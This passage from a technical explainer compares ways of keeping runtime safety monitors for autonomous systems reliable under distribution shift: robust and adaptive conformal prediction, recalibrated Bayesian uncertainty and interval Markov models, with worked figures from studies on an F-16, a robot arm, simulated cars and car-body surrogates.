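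A shift of $\varepsilon$ can therefore lower the coverage by at most $\varepsilon$, and the remedy is to aim that much higher. With $n$ calibration scores and an allowed miss share of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

For the F-16, Zhao and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.142$, so the monitor needs a nominal coverage of 94.2% to guarantee 80%. It uses the 1,885th smallest of the 2,000 scores instead of the 1,601st. This version did reach the target. The paper also covers other distance measures, known as f-divergences, which require solving a small optimisation problem numerically to find the corrected rank.

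In the simplified example with one altitude, the correction raises the amount subtracted from 2.5 to 4.7 feet. Coverage under the stronger noise is then 91%, well above the target, because the threshold has to work for every distribution within the distance and this shift is milder than the worst one.

The additional caution causes false alarms. The ordinary monitor warns when the predicted altitude is below 62.5 feet, and the robust one warns when it is below 64.7 feet. At a predicted altitude of 63.5 feet, only the robust monitor warns, but the aircraft is actually below 60 feet just 12% of the time without the shift and 16% with it.

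The method also requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than $\alpha$. A monitor with a 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases if there is no shift and 49 if the distance is 0.08. If the distance is 0.1 or more, no number of cases gives a finite bound.

### Finding out which condition is at risk

A bound on the margin of the whole requirement doesn't show which part the system may violate. Zhao and colleagues therefore also bound the prediction errors at every future time and calculate the margin from those bounds. They divide the error at each time by the largest error seen at that time in separate data, then use the highest of these ratios as the score, so a single threshold covers all times at once.

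They tested both versions on a simulated robot arm that has to show a box to a human inspector, move it slowly near that person and put it down at a target. In deployment, the box's starting position was shifted by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. With an estimated distance of 0.076, the more detailed version had over 80% coverage, as intended. An earlier method splits the allowed miss share equally between the predicted times. With 13 time steps and a miss share of 20%, it could have tolerated a distance of only 0.015.

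The detailed version is more cautious because it combines worst cases. On the F-16, it reached 80% coverage even without a correction for the shift. This extra caution can compensate for a small shift, but it isn't guaranteed to be enough.

### Knowing the distance in advance

Zhao and colleagues estimated the distances from trajectories of both the original and the shifted system, using 800 of each for the robot arm. They did this only to validate the method. A designer who had 800 deployment trajectories with known outcomes could calibrate on those directly.

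Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the approach to groups of systems, such as a drone swarm in which one drone deliberately departs from the normal control strategy. They acknowledge that the distance is "often not exactly known beforehand" and let the designer set it. If the designer sets it too low, the guarantee weakens. For example, if a monitor allows for a distance of 0.05 and the real one is 0.15, its guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 70%.

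Sometimes a designer can use the cause of a shift to calculate a limit on its size. The robot arm's box starts at a random point in a square 20 centimetres wide, and the shift moves this square by 1 centimetre along both axes. The old and new squares share about 90% of their area, so the distance between the two distributions of starting positions is about 0.10. If nothing else changes, the distance between the distributions of the monitor's scores cannot be larger than this. This calculation needs no deployment data, but no such calculation exists for a shift like "drives in another city".

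The distance also depends on whether complete trajectories or scores are compared. For the F-16, the noise differs at more than 100 time steps, so the distance between complete trajectories is about 0.7, which is far too large for the method. The distance between the scores is much smaller and is the one that affects coverage, but it is harder to work out in advance because it depends on the predictor.

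### Adjusting after each outcome

Adaptive conformal prediction requires no limit on the shift. The monitor keeps a current miss share $a_t$, uses it to set the next interval, and updates it once the true outcome is known:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g(\alpha - m_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss share, $m_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and $g$ is the step size. Suppose $a_t$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1 and $g$ is 0.05. A miss lowers $a_t$ to $0.1 + 0.05(0.1 - 1) = 0.055$, so the next interval has a target coverage of 94.5% and is wider. A hit raises $a_t$ to $0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.105$, so the next interval is slightly narrower. Nine hits offset one miss, so $a_t$ stays level only if the monitor misses one time in ten.

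Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha = \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{gT}.$$

The right side shrinks as $T$ grows because $a_t$ cannot move far outside the range from zero to one. If $a_t$ falls below zero, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so $a_t$ rises again. If $a_t$ goes above one, the interval is empty and always misses, so $a_t$ falls. The average miss rate therefore approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary.

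This guarantee covers the long-run average, not any particular moment. A monitor could satisfy it even if all its misses occurred at sharp corners. The monitor also reacts only after a miss, which may be too late if the first miss leads to a crash.

The step size determines how quickly the monitor reacts. If a sudden change makes every interval miss, a step size of 0.05 takes the share from 0.1 to below zero after three misses, and the monitor warns about everything until the share recovers. With a step size of 0.005, the share falls below zero after 23 misses. A small step also weakens the guarantee for short runs. For a target of 90%, the average coverage over 200 steps could be as low as 79.5% with a step size of 0.005, compared with 88.5% at 0.05.

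The monitor also needs the true outcomes. Lin and colleagues predict the lowest margin over the next five time steps, so they can calculate the true margin five steps later from the recorded positions. They assume the positions of the car and the obstacles are known without error. Their printed algorithm compares each new error with a threshold that already takes that error into account, instead of the one the monitor used to decide whether to warn. The coverage bound therefore doesn't strictly apply to the warnings.

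If the car responds to a warning by switching to a fallback controller, the monitor measures the fallback's margin, so there is no record of what the network would have done.

### Retraining the predictor

Wider intervals compensate for poor predictions but cause more false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore add incremental learning, which improves the predictor itself. The monitor saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, sorts them into groups of similar motion, and trains an additional predictor for each group. At runtime, it chooses the predictor whose group best fits the car's recent motion. It keeps the original predictor because a retrained one can get worse at motion it used to predict well. In their tests, one retrained predictor improved at corners but got worse on straight stretches.

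The tests of the monitor used two simulated cars, with 90% target coverage and a step size of 0.005. A small car drove round a square hallway using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light. The shifts removed some lidar rays or added noise to the readings. A race car was trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. Each cell in the table gives the share of violations detected, followed by the share of warnings that were correct.

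| Test | Predicted margin only | Ordinary conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, no shift | 40%, 93% | 66%, 68% | 90%, 56% | not tested |
| Small car, five rays missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car, strongest noise | 79%, 97% | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, five other vehicles | 82%, 71% | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

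With five other vehicles on the track, adaptive intervals detected more violations than ordinary conformal intervals, but 46% of their warnings were false, compared with 33% for the ordinary ones. Retraining the predictor reduced the adaptive intervals' false warnings to 41%. Under strong noise, retraining raised their precision to that of ordinary conformal intervals, and they detected more violations. The car has to drive in the new conditions before the predictor can be retrained, so the first drives don't benefit.

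The test with missing rays shows that a monitor can miss many violations even when its average coverage is nearly right. Ordinary conformal prediction had 88% coverage, close to the target, but the monitor detected only 56% of violations. The adaptive rule had little to correct because average coverage was already close to the target, and it detected no more violations. The predictor was inaccurate at corners, where the car was most likely to hit a wall, and only retraining fixed that.

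In the other tests, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell well below 90%. On the small car, it dropped from 92% without a shift to 72% with the strongest noise. On the race car, it was only 83% even without a shift, probably because successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable. With five other vehicles, it was 64%. Retraining alone raised the 72% to 87% and the 64% to 83%. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed within its theoretical limits throughout and moved towards 90%.

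Lin and colleagues also tested robust conformal prediction, but an error in the implementation seems likely. Its coverage was between 25% and 52%, far below that of ordinary conformal prediction. They attribute this to shifts larger than the method allows. Such shifts can explain coverage below 90%, but not coverage below that of the ordinary method if both use the same calibration scores, because the robust threshold is then at least as high. The race car also had only about ten calibration trajectories, while the chosen distance of 0.03 requires at least 14.

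Their distance estimates still give reason for caution about using the robust method. The estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.45 under the shifts, and even without a shift they were 0.14 and 0.16, above the limit of 0.1 for a 90% target. Part of this may be sampling error, since two small samples from the same distribution always differ somewhat.

### Whether Bayesian uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs

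In principle, a Bayesian neural network should become less certain away from its training data, because the many networks that fit that data can disagree elsewhere. But the sampled networks share a design and a training set, so they may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) measures whether uncertainty keeps up with error when the inputs change. Its networks are surrogates, which quickly approximate the results of long engineering simulations. They are not safety monitors, and the study involves no alarms.

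For the main test, they trained networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of fastbacks, cars with a sloping rear. They then tested the networks on new fastbacks, on notchbacks, which have a distinct boot, and on estate cars. They compared three methods:

- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs, in a version that learns its own dropout rates;
- a deep ensemble of five networks;
- a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process, with a second output that estimates the typical remaining error.

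The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals. Tangsali and colleagues recalibrated the intervals by multiplying the stated uncertainty by one fixed factor per predicted quantity, which they chose using 100 other fastbacks.

| Method | Fastbacks, raw | Fastbacks, recalibrated | Notchbacks, recalibrated | Estates, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
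| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The raw spread of the two sampling methods was much too narrow, and recalibration widened it by a factor of 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout and 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble. The factor for the Gaussian process was only 1.2 to 1.4, mainly because its spread included an estimate of remaining error, which the other two methods lacked. The standard deviation from its Bayesian posterior was about a tenth of the total, and nearly all the rest came from that estimate.

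Recalibration worked well for new fastbacks, but the methods ranked differently on other body styles. On estates, the Gaussian process had the best coverage before recalibration and the worst afterwards, while the ensemble had the best recalibrated coverage. The Gaussian process still ranked first on all three body styles by a score that also rewards accurate predictions and narrow intervals.

Every method's uncertainty grew less than its error. On estates, the ensemble's typical pressure error was 35% larger than on fastbacks, but its stated uncertainty was only 11% larger. For the Gaussian process, the figures were 24% and 4%, and for dropout 18% and 3%. Multiplying all uncertainties by a constant can't fix this, because it widens the intervals for familiar and unfamiliar cars alike. The ensemble's coverage held up anyway, perhaps because coverage is averaged over the whole surface and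 four predicted quantities, which can hide large pressure errors in one area.

Uncertainty was also an unreliable sign that a car was unfamiliar. It distinguished estates from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.88 for the ensemble, 0.72 for the Gaussian process and 0.65 for dropout. For notchbacks, all three methods were close to chance, at 0.45 to 0.56.

Results were worse in a second test on aircraft wing sections, where the networks had to predict the airflow at angles above and below the range in their training data. This test covered only the Gaussian process and dropout. After recalibration on familiar angles, the typical error at the new angles was 4.7 times the stated standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. If the errors were normally distributed, 95% intervals would contain the true value only about a third of the time for the Gaussian process and two thirds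 for dropout. Dropout looks better here partly because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles, so there was less room for them to get worse.

These results show that a designer can't assume the practical approximations will respond strongly enough. A more exact posterior, such as one sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, might respond better, but the study did not test that method.

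### Building in caution where data are scarce

Another way to make a monitor more uncertain in unfamiliar situations is to build that uncertainty into its model of the system. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) model a system by the probabilities of moving from one state to another, with an interval for each probability. Suppose an interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and counts as ten earlier observations. If the system then makes the move on 2 of 10 occasions, the interval becomes 0.105 to 0.595. With 200 of 1,000 occasions, it becomes 0.198 to 0.208. The monitor calculates risk from the least favourable values in the intervals, so it is most cautious in states with few observations.

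In one simulation of two robots that might collide, a model that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while a model that used probability intervals almost never did. However, the study did not test a shift in deployment, and the intervals protect only against a lack of data. If the other robot starts to behave differently in a common situation, the interval for that situation will be wrong but still narrow, because it was calculated from many examples of the old behaviour.

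### What each response needs and costs

| Response | What the designer needs | Coverage under a shift | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust conformal | A limit on the shift, smaller than the allowed miss share | Guaranteed on average for any shift within the limit | More from the first day, even if nothing changes |
| Adaptive conformal | The true outcome soon after each prediction | Guaranteed as a long-run average for any shift | More after each miss, fewer after a run of hits |
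| Bayesian, recalibrated | Labelled data for the rescaling, and sampled networks that disagree on unfamiliar inputs | Not guaranteed | Few additional ones if uncertainty hardly grows, but more missed failures |

Adaptive prediction requires observed outcomes. These are easy to get for a robot that records its own position, or for an insulin pump whose glucose forecast is checked half an hour later. They are much harder to get for a chatbot, because a person may have to judge whether each reply was harmful. For a landing aircraft, the error in the position estimate may not be known until the aircraft is on the ground.

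Unlike adaptive prediction, robust prediction protects the first drive, but it stays conservative as long as the designer keeps the same limit. A monitor could start with the robust threshold and switch to adaptive updates as outcomes arrive. This would preserve the adaptive guarantee, which holds for any starting value.

These methods can't guarantee coverage without either a credible limit on the shift or a supply of true outcomes. If both are missing, the designer needs evidence that doesn't depend on past data, such as the landing system's check of the predicted corners against the known shape of the runway.
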